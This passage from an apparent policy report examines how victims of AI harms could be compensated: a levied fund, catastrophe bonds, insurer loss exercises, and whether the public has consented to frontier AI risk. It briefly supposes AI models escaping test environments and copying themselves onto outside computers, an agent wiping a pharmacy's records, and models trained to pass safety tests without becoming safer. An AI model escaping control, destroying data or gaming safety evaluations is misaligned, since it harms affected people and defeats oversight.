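The 45% figure for legal costs is realistic, since the American vaccine programme spent about 45 cents on lawyers for every dollar it awarded in fiscal 2025. A fund that people could use without a lawyer might spend much less. If claims of every kind doubled, the fund would fall about $600 million short each year, and the levy would have to rise to 0.8%.

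### When nobody can tell who was harmed

Some injuries look the same whatever caused them. Suppose an attack shuts down several hospitals for a week, and 100 patients die when 80 would normally have died. The attack killed about 20 of them, but their deaths may look just like the others. If the fund presumes that the attack caused every death, it will pay $75 million, five times too much. If it requires proof that the attack was the more likely cause of each death, it may pay nothing, for the same reason that the water companies in the earlier example would lose in court.

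The fund could instead pay each family a fifth of the usual award, or $150,000. The $15 million total would match the harm the attack did, but the families of the 20 victims would get far less than they lost. This method also needs a reliable estimate of how many people would have died anyway. Investigators can make one for a hospital, but not for a patient whose doctor has gradually lost skills by relying on AI. The fund should leave out such slow and widespread harms until there is better evidence.

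A table that is too generous could bankrupt the fund, and KFF warns that this could happen if the vaccine table expands to common conditions such as autism. The American vaccine fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025, enough for about 34,000 awards at the recent average, before legal fees. US health officials estimate that about 1 in 31 eight-year-olds has autism. At that rate, more than 100,000 of the children born each year would have it.

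### Does a levy make developers careless?

The American vaccine tax does not depend on a product's safety record. Manufacturers pay the same tax on flu and hepatitis A vaccines, although between 2006 and 2024 flu vaccines led to about three paid claims per million doses and hepatitis A vaccines to about 0.4. This matters less because regulators check vaccines and many of the claims concern badly placed needles, which a manufacturer cannot prevent. An AI fund would have more reason to charge careless companies extra.

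A developer with a quarter of the industry's revenue might be able to buy a safeguard for $50 million a year that would reduce the fund's costs by $100 million a year. If every developer pays the same percentage of its revenue, this developer's levy would fall by only $25 million, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. If its levy depended entirely on the claims its own models caused, the levy would fall by the full $100 million, and the developer would buy the safeguard.

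A levy that depended partly on the developer's own record would also work. If a share *w* of the levy depends on its record, the developer saves 100*w* + 25(1 − *w*) million dollars, which is more than $50 million when *w* is above one-third. American employers pay for no-fault workers' compensation in a similar way, through premiums that usually reflect their past claims.

Past claims are a poor guide to rare disasters, though, because a reckless developer can go years without causing one, so the levy should also rise when a model escapes a test environment or an outside audit finds weak safeguards. The penalty for hiding such a failure would have to exceed the saving from a lower levy. The fund could also sue a careless developer to recover what it had paid victims, and unlike a patient with a $40,000 claim, it could afford a long case over causation.

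### One event could empty the fund

After ten years without a disaster, the budgeted reserve would hold about $2 billion before interest. If attacks on hospitals then seriously injured 20,000 people, the awards would come to $3 billion, or $4.35 billion with legal and other costs. The fund would be $2.35 billion short, which is more than the entire levy raises in two years.

A government could lend the fund the difference and recover it from developers. Repaying the loan over ten years would add about 0.12% of revenue to the levy, plus interest. That would work as long as the disaster did not wipe out the developers' revenue. A loan would not be enough after a $500 billion catastrophe, since the reserve would cover only 0.4% of the loss. The law should therefore specify in advance who gets paid first if money runs out, perhaps putting urgent medical care ahead of compensation for pain and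 suffering.

The fund would also need a way to add staff quickly. The American emergency programme received 491 claims in its first decade and then 13,333 in response to the pandemic, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor. Even a fund with plenty of money could leave victims waiting for years if too few people were reading claims.

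## Can catastrophe bonds pass AI risk to investors?

A catastrophe bond is an investment whose buyers lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers have used these bonds since the 1990s, mostly for hurricanes and earthquakes, because investors together have far more money than the insurance industry. Investors also pay at the start, whereas members of an industry mutual may owe money only after an accident, when they might no longer have it.

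### How a catastrophe bond works

Suppose an AI developer wants $500 million of cover:

1. The developer, known as the sponsor, sets up a special company that does nothing except run the bond.
2. Investors buy the bond from the special company for $500 million, typically for about three years.
3. The company keeps their money as collateral in safe assets, such as short-term government debt.
4. Each year, the sponsor pays a percentage of the $500 million, called the risk spread. Investors receive the spread plus the interest on the collateral, and the two together are their coupon.
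5. If the trigger occurs, the company pays some or all of the collateral to the sponsor, and investors lose that amount. If it does not, they get their money back when the bond ends.

With a 6% spread, the sponsor pays $30 million a year. If the bond has a 2% chance of paying out in full each year, the expected payout is only $10 million. A real bond from 2026 has similar terms. The insurer AXA XL bought $67.5 million of cover against American hurricanes and terrorism, with an expected loss of 2.16% and a spread of 6%, according to Artemis' *AXA XL’s new catastrophe bond is the first ever*. (Artemis is a trade news site.)

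The extra $20 million a year compensates investors for risking their entire investment, and the sponsor gets cover from money that has already been set aside. An ordinary insurer can hold much less than a dollar for each dollar of cover because its customers are unlikely to claim all at once. A catastrophe bond has to hold the full amount, and Trout and colleagues attribute its high price to this requirement. They estimate that such bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market.

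Anthropic could pay a $500 million claim from its own cash, so it would gain little from this bond. A developer with $50 million would also gain little, because it would pay $30 million a year to protect $50 million. The smaller developer's victims would gain most from the bond, but the developer would probably buy this cover only if the law required it.

Victims would also need the payout to go to them. In the earlier bankruptcy example, suppliers took a third of the money left for ordinary claims. If a $500 million payout were added to that money, victims would receive about $333 million of the payout. The bond's terms could instead send the whole payout to a trust for victims.

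### Three kinds of trigger

| Trigger | The bond pays when | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | The sponsor's own losses pass a limit | The payout closely matches the loss | Adding up and checking claims can take years |
| Industry loss | Losses across the whole industry pass a limit | Investors do not have to rely on the sponsor's accounts | The sponsor's share of the loss may be unusual |
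| Measurement | A reading such as air pressure passes a limit | Payment can be fast | The reading may be a poor guide to the loss |

Cyber bonds have used all three, according to the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body. The first cyber bond from the insurer Beazley would pay if claims from a cyber attack passed $300 million, as Insurance Insider's *Beazley raises 45mn from first cyber cat bond* reported. The payout on another, from the reinsurer Hannover Re, depends on how long a cloud computing service is down.

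Basis risk is the risk that a bond pays when there is no loss, or fails to pay when there is one. Suppose an AI bond pays if a model copies itself onto 1,000 computers outside its developer's control. The bond would pay if a model spread to 5,000 idle computers and did no damage, but not if a model got into 10 computers and shut down a hospital.

A trigger can also depend on a government's decision. AXA XL's terrorism cover uses an index that counts an attack only if the American government certifies it under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. The act expires in 2027, but the bond runs until June 2028. Artemis reported that the House of Representatives had passed an extension to 2034, but it had not yet become law. Without the extension, nobody would certify attacks in the bond's last months.

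### The pandemic bonds that paid late

In 2017, the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to help poor countries respond to pandemics, and arranged another $105 million of cover through related contracts. An Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of Congo the following year and killed more than 2,200 people. A separate cash fund sent money, but the bonds paid nothing because their terms required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and only a few people died in neighbouring Uganda.

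The bonds paid out for COVID-19 only after it had spread around the world. Their terms ruled out any payment in the first 12 weeks of an outbreak and required evidence that cases were still growing. The outbreak met these conditions in mid-April 2020, about five weeks after the World Health Organization had called it a pandemic. Sixty-four countries shared about $196 million, an average of about $3 million each. The World Bank dropped its plans for a second series.

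These conditions protected investors from paying for small outbreaks that would soon have ended. But money is most useful early in an epidemic, when health workers can still contain it. An AI bond meant to pay for containing a runaway model would have the same problem if investors insisted on paying only after the damage was obvious.

### Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa

Jamaica's bond worked much better. Hurricane Melissa struck the island on October 28, 2025, and ten days later the World Bank (2025) announced that Jamaica would receive the full $150 million. The payout depended on the storm's central pressure and path, which an outside firm checked against the agreed limits. The money was due by December 1, according to Business Insurance's *Jamaica to receive full $150 million cat bond payout*.

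Besides the bond payout, Jamaica received nearly $92 million from a Caribbean insurance pool, according to the World Bank's *Jamaica Preparedness Delivers After Devastating Hurricane* (2025). Together, the bond and the pool paid about $242 million, less than 3% of the $8.8 billion in physical damage estimated by the World Bank. They were meant to give the government quick cash for the emergency, not to rebuild the island.

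The same bond had paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl damaged homes and farms in July 2024, because the storm's pressure did not fall low enough near Jamaica.

Losing all their money did not put investors off. In May 2026, the World Bank (2026) sold a replacement bond that gives Jamaica $200 million of cover, and investors wanted to buy more than was on offer. They could accept the loss partly because they had a good idea of the odds. Meteorologists have more than a century of storm records and can measure a hurricane's pressure from an aircraft. By contrast, a developer's private logs may be the only record of what an AI model did.

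### Cyber bonds and the size of the market

Beazley sponsored the first cyber catastrophe bond in January 2023, for $45 million. By the end of 2025, the market for widely traded cyber bonds had grown to $1.235 billion, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. New sales then slowed. Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026) found only one cyber bond in the year to September, a renewal of Hannover Re's. In November, Beazley sought at least $200 million from another bond, according to *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (Evans, 2026).

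These bonds are better evidence of what investors charge for a new risk than of how payouts would work, because even the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 did not trigger them.

Investors in cyber bonds already bear some AI risk, because a model could help an attacker cause a covered loss. The investment manager Man Group argued in July 2026 that the bonds should be fairly well protected from more capable models, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news*. Most of the bonds pay only if a single event causes a very large loss. If AI helped criminals carry out 1,000 attacks costing $1 million each, insurers would face $1 billion of claims, but no single attack would come near Beazley's $300 million limit. This protects investors, but the bonds would not help insurers with one of the likelier ways AI could raise losses. A recent bond from the insurer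 Chubb adds up losses over a period, so it is better suited to covering many smaller attacks.

The catastrophe bond market passed $66 billion in November 2026, after more than $20 billion of new bonds that year (Evans, *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026*, 2026). A wider group of similar investments reached $136 billion in 2025 (Bloomberg, *Surge in Hedge Fund Money Transforms an Old Insurance Market*, 2026). A $500 billion loss from an AI catastrophe would be more than seven times the size of the bond market, most of which already covers natural disasters. The market could grow if returns were good, but for years AI bonds could realistically cover only a small part of such a loss.

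### Reti and Weil's proposal

In January 2026, Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil proposed bonds for AI catastrophes in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*. Weil is the law professor who favours punitive damages for near misses. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, according to AI Frontiers' *Daniel Reti*, so he could gain business from such a market.

Frontier developers would sponsor the bonds, either voluntarily or because regulators required it for a licence. Reti and Weil consider triggers based on court awards, measurable events and total AI losses across the industry. They also suggest a combination in which a technical failure would move the money into escrow and a court would later decide whether to release it. Investors could not then take their money back during a long lawsuit, but victims would still have to wait for the verdict.

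The spread would include a surcharge based on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent score of each developer's safety practices. Safer developers would pay less, as borrowers with good credit ratings do.

Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and add four to six times that amount as compensation for uncertainty, which gives a yearly price of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Their price is in line with what cyber bonds cost:

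| Bond | Spread as a multiple of expected loss | Yearly price of $500 million of cover at a 2% expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| AXA XL, hurricanes and terrorism | 2.8 | $28 million |
| Property bonds, 2025 average | 3.0 | $30 million |
| Chubb's latest cyber bond | 5.4 | $54 million |
| Beazley's latest cyber bond | 5.1 to 8.5 | $51 million to $85 million |
| Proposed AI bonds | 5 to 7 | $50 million to $70 million |

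The comparison is rough, since investors usually want a higher multiple when a payout is less likely. Cyber bonds have become cheaper with experience. Artemis reports multiples of 10.5 to 11.3 on Beazley's 2024 bonds, and one explanation for the fall is that sponsors now tell investors more about the risks they insure.

No developer appears to have issued an AI catastrophe bond by early December 2026. In September, Brittany Baker of CyberCube, which models cyber risk, told Artemis that AI would bring opportunities to the market in the future.

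### Would the price make developers safer?

The surcharge would be too small to matter much at the market size Reti and Weil expect at first. Suppose five developers each have $100 million of cover, and a careless one pays 14% while a careful one pays 10%. The careful developer saves $4 million a year, so it would take 250 years to recover the cost of the $1 billion safeguard in the earlier examples. If the market grew to $5 billion, the saving would be $40 million a year, which might pay for more testing but still not for the safeguard.

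The index could have more influence than the price. A regulator could refuse a licence to a developer with a poor score, and customers might avoid that developer. But these effects would come from the index, and regulators could use an index without any bonds.

Someone would also have to guard against inflated scores. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage investments they were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A developer that chose and paid its own assessor could expect similarly generous scores. It might also train its models to do well on the index's tests without making them much safer.

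### Pricing a risk with no history

Investors would learn little about the right price from ten years without a payout. The chance of such a decade would be 82% if the yearly chance of a payout were 2%, and 98% if it were 0.2%. Investors would therefore struggle to tell these two risks apart, although the expected yearly payout on a $500 million bond would be $10 million at 2% and $1 million at 0.2%. The AI models would also have changed many times during the decade.

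Investors can still buy a risk they cannot measure well if the price leaves room for error. At a 12% spread, they would roughly break even if the yearly chance of losing everything were 12%, six times what Reti and Weil assume. AXA XL's bond is some evidence that investors will accept a rare risk that depends on human decisions. But it covers hurricanes and terrorism under a single limit, so its price does not show what they would charge for terrorism alone.

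Reti and Weil argue that if AI bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could equally mean that investors did not understand the trigger. Baker attributes the slow market for cyber bonds in 2026 to cheap ordinary reinsurance, which left few insurers wanting to sponsor bonds even though plenty of investors wanted to buy them.

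Trout and colleagues doubt that bond prices would reveal much, because the product is complicated and developers know far more than investors. Someone would still have to do the expensive work of assessing the AI models. Trout's company sells AI insurance, which competes with bonds, but the point is sound because investors in hurricane bonds rely on a model that specialists have already built, and no comparable model exists for AI catastrophes.

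### What developers know and control

A developer would know about worrying test results before investors did, and could buy more cover shortly before releasing a model that its own staff thought was dangerous. Investors would expect this and charge everyone more, and careful developers might decide the cover was too expensive. Requiring every developer to hold the same amount of cover at all times would help, as would publishing test results before each bond sale.

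A developer may also be able to influence whether the trigger occurs, whereas Jamaica cannot cause a hurricane. Suppose a bond pays $100 million when a model escapes onto 1,000 outside computers, and the escape costs the developer $20 million. The developer would gain $80 million. It probably would not cause an escape deliberately, given the damage to its reputation, but it would have less reason to prevent one. Limiting the payout to proven losses would remove the profit but slow payment.

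On the other hand, the payout would give a developer a reason to report an accident, whereas large punitive damages would give it a reason to hide one. If the bond paid victims directly, the developer would have less reason to report, but it would still want them to be paid because the payments would reduce what it owed them.

### When markets fall at the same time

Hurricane bonds appeal to investors partly because storms have little effect on the stock market. An AI catastrophe could cause serious losses on both an AI bond and the stock market. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the top AI-related companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 stock index since ChatGPT's launch. A pension fund that lost $50 million on an AI bond might lose billions on its shares in the same week. It would therefore want a higher spread than it would accept for a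 hurricane bond with the same odds of loss.

Reti and Weil acknowledge this and suggest that investors could also bet against technology shares. That might work for a hedge fund, but whoever took the other side of the bet would lose money in the catastrophe instead. The fund would also lose money on the bet in every year that technology shares rose.

The collateral would be safer than most other sources of money for victims because it would already be invested in government debt, which usually holds its value when shares fall.

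But even safe collateral is useful only while banks and courts still work. Somebody has to establish that the trigger occurred, order the payment and transfer the money. If a catastrophe destroyed financial records or stopped payments for months, victims might not be paid until after the worst of it.

The risk of extinction would not affect the bond's price, because investors would not demand compensation for losing money in a disaster that killed them too. If an AI model had a 2% yearly chance of causing a disaster that the bond could pay for and a 1% chance of killing everyone, investors would charge roughly the same as if the second chance were zero. Reti and Weil hope that the bonds would also reduce the worst risks by encouraging better safety standards. The bonds might do so where the same safeguard prevents both kinds of disaster, but a developer would save no money by preventing extinction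 alone.

### Asking insurers to estimate the damage

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a cheaper first step, in which the American government would require insurers to estimate their losses in hypothetical AI catastrophes. Their model is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created in 2002. Insurers had begun excluding terrorism from their policies after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Banks often required terrorism cover for loans, and Trout and colleagues describe how its loss grounded commercial flights and halted major building projects.

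The program requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and shares the cost of a very large attack. An insurer first pays a deductible of 20% of its relevant yearly premiums. Above that, the government pays 80% and the insurer 20%. If an insurer with $1 billion of relevant premiums faced $700 million of claims, it would pay the first $200 million plus 20% of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government would pay the other $400 million. If the industry's total losses are below a legal threshold, the government must recover some or all of its spending through charges on later policies.

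A similar backstop for AI could lead insurers to again cover risks they now exclude, but it could also make them less careful. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism program a straight subsidy, because insurers pay nothing for it in advance, and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard.

Carpenter and colleagues are more interested in the program's yearly exercise, in which the Treasury describes an attack in detail and insurers calculate what they and the government would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. All but small insurers have had to take part since 2017, and the program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

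Carpenter and colleagues answer the objection that AI catastrophes are too unpredictable for catastrophe bonds by arguing that much of the damage would be familiar whatever caused it. An insurer can estimate the cost of a week without cloud computing in the same way whether a terrorist or an AI agent is responsible. This argument works well for blackouts and shutdowns, but less well for a long chain of failures that nobody has thought to describe.

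The exercise also could not show how likely a disaster was, only what it would cost, and investors need both to price a bond. Developers' test results would be a better starting point for estimating the likelihood.

Insurers normally estimate what their own policies would pay. As they exclude AI from more policies, their estimates could fall even if the danger were growing. The government should ask them to estimate the excluded losses as well. If insurers estimated that a $100 billion disaster would lead to $30 billion of claims, legislators would know beforehand that victims would bear the other $70 billion unless someone else paid it.

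## Has the public agreed to the risk by use, vote or opinion?

Pools, funds and bonds would all leave victims bearing part of any large enough loss, so it matters whether they have agreed to the risk. Using an AI model is weak evidence of agreement, and no electorate appears to have voted on the question. In polls, most Americans say they want slower development and independent safety standards, which is hard to read as consent to how developers work now. But pollsters rarely ask how much risk people would accept for the benefits.

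### What users agree to

People who open an account make a contract with the developer. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), they rely on a model's output at their "sole risk". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) has similar wording. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also requires users to supervise their AI agents and makes users responsible for what the agents do on their behalf.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
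|---|---|---|
| Most the developer will owe a user, where the law allows a limit | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| The same limit for a $20-a-month subscriber | $240 | $120 |
| Who is responsible for an agent's actions | The user | The user |
| Who must cover the developer's costs if an outsider sues over the use | Business users | Any user |

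OpenAI's users also agree to bring disputes individually, and to take most of them to a private arbitrator unless they opt out within 30 days.

Users have expressly consented, but only to a narrow set of risks. The warnings they see cover wrong answers and agents that do not behave as intended. Anthropic put its warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, for investors.

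A contract also cannot normally take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it. Suzanne Adams's son accepted OpenAI's terms by using ChatGPT, but she did not, so the terms should not be a defence to her estate's lawsuit. Green (2023) makes the same point about self-driving cars in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, noting that the buyer signs forms but nobody asks the pedestrians the car might hit.

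Under the terms, if a subscriber's agent wipes a pharmacy's records and the pharmacy sues Anthropic, Anthropic can ask the subscriber to reimburse it. That could ruin the subscriber, but it does not mean the pharmacy agreed to the risk.

### Does widespread use show acceptance?

The case for tacit consent is that people's actions are better evidence than their answers to pollsters. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, 46% of American adults said they used AI tools at least weekly (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Warnings about AI are hard to miss, and people who thought the danger was intolerable could stop using it.

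It is fair to argue that people who use AI accept its everyday risks. Someone who has seen a chatbot make mistakes and still uses it to plan a holiday has probably accepted the risk that it will recommend a bad hotel.

Using a model does not show consent to catastrophic risks, because a subscriber who cancels loses a useful tool while her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe stays almost exactly the same. She could think the developer's conduct is outrageous and still sensibly pay $20 a month. Many people seem to be in roughly this position. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% of adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Only 27% of that group had never used AI tools.

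David Hume made a similar objection in 1748 to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. People who want to escape the risks of frontier AI do not have even the option of leaving, because every country is exposed.

Many users also lack information or a real choice. Just under half of the survey's respondents could correctly assess AI's ability to deceive people, and some employees have to use AI at work. The argument cannot apply to non-users, who have done nothing that could count as accepting the risk.

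### What legislatures have decided

Elected representatives could agree on the public's behalf, which Green considers more practical than giving everyone a consent form. But frontier development is legal mainly because legislatures have not banned it. None of the legislatures discussed below has said how large a risk of catastrophe developers may impose.

| Legislature | What it decided | Result for frontier developers |
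|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | Passed the AI Act in March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 | They may sell their most capable models if they assess and reduce serious risks |
| US Congress | Passed no law regulating frontier development | No limits from Congress |
| California | Passed a stricter safety bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, then SB 53 in 2025 | They must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
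| New York | Passed the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 | Duties similar to California's |
| South Korea | Passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 | Developers of the largest models must manage their risks |

The European law comes closest to consent by proxy, because an elected parliament considered serious risks and allowed the models on conditions. But that parliament does not represent Wanjiru, the dialysis patient in Nairobi. It also voted in 2024, when the models were much less capable.

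Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Congress had still not regulated the technology in November 2026. This does not necessarily mean that Congress knew about the risks and chose to accept them. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome opposition, so a limit that 55 senators wanted could still fail. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Senators who were content with the risk would have had little reason to protect the states' power to regulate it.

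### What voters were asked

Democrats won control of the US Congress in the November 2026 election, and Swenson reports that they have stressed the need to regulate AI. If the result was a mandate on AI at all, it was for more limits, but the candidates also had positions on many other subjects.

Many voters also saw little difference between the parties on AI. In a September AP-NORC Center poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats to handle AI better, 21% trusted the Republicans, and 39% said neither party could do a good job (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

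AI was not a priority for most voters either. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% of voters did both, since 25% expected extinction but did not give AI that priority. People who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely to prioritize AI than everyone else (about 7% compared with about 5%).

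This could mean that people accept the risk, that they do not think their vote will affect it, or that they told the pollster "likely" without really believing it. A voter who cannot pay the rent may reasonably put housing first and still object to the risk.

### Asking people directly

Citizens' assemblies and similar exercises let participants learn about a subject before giving their opinion. A few have dealt with AI, and AI developers have run their own consultations.

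| Exercise | Who took part | What they considered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11 members of the public | Debates held around the government's AI safety summit | Recommendations, with no power to enforce them |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles that a chatbot should follow | Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results |
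| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 randomly chosen people | The place of AI in Europe | Advice to politicians, after negotiators had agreed on the main terms of the AI Act |
| OpenAI's collective alignment project, 2025 | About 1,000 people in several countries | Which answers from a model they preferred | OpenAI changed some of its published rules for its models |

The developers' exercises had a real effect, but they concerned how a model should behave. Neither company asked participants whether it should release a more capable model, or what chance of a catastrophe would be too high. Participants' views on how a chatbot should refuse requests don't show that they agreed to anyone building it.

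Sixty people also cannot consent for everyone in Europe. If they are a fair sample, their conclusions may predict what the public would think after studying the subject, which is evidence of hypothetical consent. An assembly that considered catastrophic risk directly and had access to developers' test results would be much more useful than any of these exercises.

### What the polls found

Far more people have answered opinion polls. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed this. Three-quarters had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In Australia, Roy Morgan (2025) asked about extinction, and Minderoo's *Data Privacy Data Centres and Copyright* covered regulation. The Pew Research Center asked people in 25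 countries, including Kenya, how they felt about AI's growing role in daily life.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labow, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 25% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | What should American AI companies do? | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
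| Bryson Gillette, September to October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% never or only once proven safe, 16% as normal business or faster |
| Roy Morgan, October 2025 | 1,413 Australian adults | Is AI a risk of human extinction in the next two decades? | About 25% yes |
| Minderoo, 2026 | Australians | Which rules do you prefer? | 36% strict even if innovation slows, 53% balanced |
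| Pew, 2025 | Adults in 25 countries | Are you more concerned or excited? | In the median country, 34% more concerned, 16% more excited, 42% equally both |

Most people in these polls do not reject AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that American adults saw both risks and benefits in a survey of 2,519 people. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83% thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts. Many people might agree to the risk if developers met certain conditions. Noetel (2026) reports that nine in ten Australians would trust AI more with safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits and incident reporting.

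The results depend on the wording. In Minderoo's poll, 36% of Australians chose strict rules when a "balanced" option was available, but 69% did when they had only two options. Some people also agree with proposals that contradict each other. Bryson Gillette found that heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among people who work on AI, but 52% of them also supported unrestricted development.

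What people hear about AI also affects how worried they are. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages described nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

These problems make it hard to say exactly what the public would accept, but they do little to support the claim that it has already agreed. Several pollsters, using different questions, found that most Americans favour slower or more tightly controlled development. A developer that claimed public consent would need evidence to the contrary, and there is very little.

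### The demand for strong public buy-in

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, and the early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

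Signing the statement is a deliberate public act, unlike answering a poll, and an express refusal. The signatures are therefore enough to show that agreement is not unanimous, but not what most people think, because nobody counts the people who read the statement and decided not to sign.

The statement does not specify how much support would be strong enough, or whose. If a future survey found 60% support in the United States and 30% in Kenya, the statement would not settle whether that was enough. In the institute's own survey, only 16% of Americans were "bought in" to superhuman AI, which would fall short of any plausible threshold. But the institute wants a ban, and it told respondents that critics warn of extreme risks, though also that supporters expect enormous benefits.

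It also concerns a technology that developers are still trying to build, so someone could sign it and still be happy with the models already on sale.

### How much risk would people accept?

An Australian survey comes closest to measuring whether the public has agreed to the risk. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of 933 respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The chance of dying on a commercial flight is about 1 in 30 million, and such flights kill about 150 people a year. The researchers say experts assess AI's risk as at least 4,000 times higher. If that ratio applied to yearly deaths, AI would kill 600,000 people a year.

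The gap is so large that a moderate error in the estimates would not close it. But people who expect AI to be as safe as flying may still accept a greater risk, just as they may expect hospitals to be as safe as aeroplanes and still go to one when they are ill. A better survey would describe the benefits, give different groups different odds of an accident, and find the odds at which most people refuse. It could ask one group whether a new cancer treatment would justify a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident that killed a million people, and ask another group the same question with a yearly chance of one in a million.

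The engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from behaviour instead. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared deaths per hour of exposure with a rough money value for the benefits of each activity. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with the same benefit, such as living with a public electricity supply. He also found that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit:

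*R* ∝ *B*³

Doubling the benefit would therefore justify eight times the risk. Together, the two findings imply that an involuntary activity needs about ten times the benefit of a voluntary one to justify the same risk, because 10³ is 1,000.

If that were right, a level of risk that a developer's customers accept for themselves could be 1,000 times too high for a non-user who gains as much. A non-user who gains less would have an even stronger objection.

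Later researchers found good reasons to distrust the figure. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reworked Starr's data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on how they handled the data. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies. They tolerated more risk from voluntary activities, but also from familiar and controllable ones. Later work by the same group suggested that people dislike involuntary risks largely because those risks are often also dreadful or catastrophic.

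Starr's method also treats the risks people have lived with as risks they have accepted, although they may not have known about them or been able to avoid them. Treating a ChatGPT subscription as consent to a catastrophe is the same mistake. Starr's broader finding is more believable than the figure of 1,000. Frontier AI is involuntary for non-users, unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic, so people would probably demand a lower risk from it than from skiing, but Starr's data can't be used to determine how much lower.

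### What investors hear and what the public hears

Chakravorti points out that investors in Anthropic received 69,800 words on what could go wrong. The document covers rogue agents and lost jobs, but as possible costs to the company. It mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of professional skills. Anthropic also warns investors that its public statements about AI's dangers could be used against it in litigation. That risk gives a company a reason to tell the public less.

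Chakravorti's proposed "Public Risk Statement" would partly correct this by describing the risks to everyone else. The prospectus is already public, but a patient or teacher would struggle to work out from it what the company's models might do to a hospital or school.

Better information would still not amount to consent, because a bystander who reads a Public Risk Statement remains exposed to the risk. A company could even argue later that the public had been warned and had not objected. People would have some way to refuse, at least collectively, if the company had to publish the statement before deployment and answer objections, and if a regulator could postpone the release.

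### Refusing through the courts

Some organisations are trying to refuse the risk on the public's behalf. On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models, Swenson reports. Public Citizen calls the case a landmark in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

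The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Their evidence includes cases of models escaping from tests and attacking government websites, and warnings from the companies' leaders. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

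The plaintiffs also say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. A private party can sue under the unfair competition law only if it has lost money or property. In 2023, California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test by spending resources in response to the conduct it complains about. A resident who does not want to be exposed to the risk but has lost no money or property could not bring the same claim.

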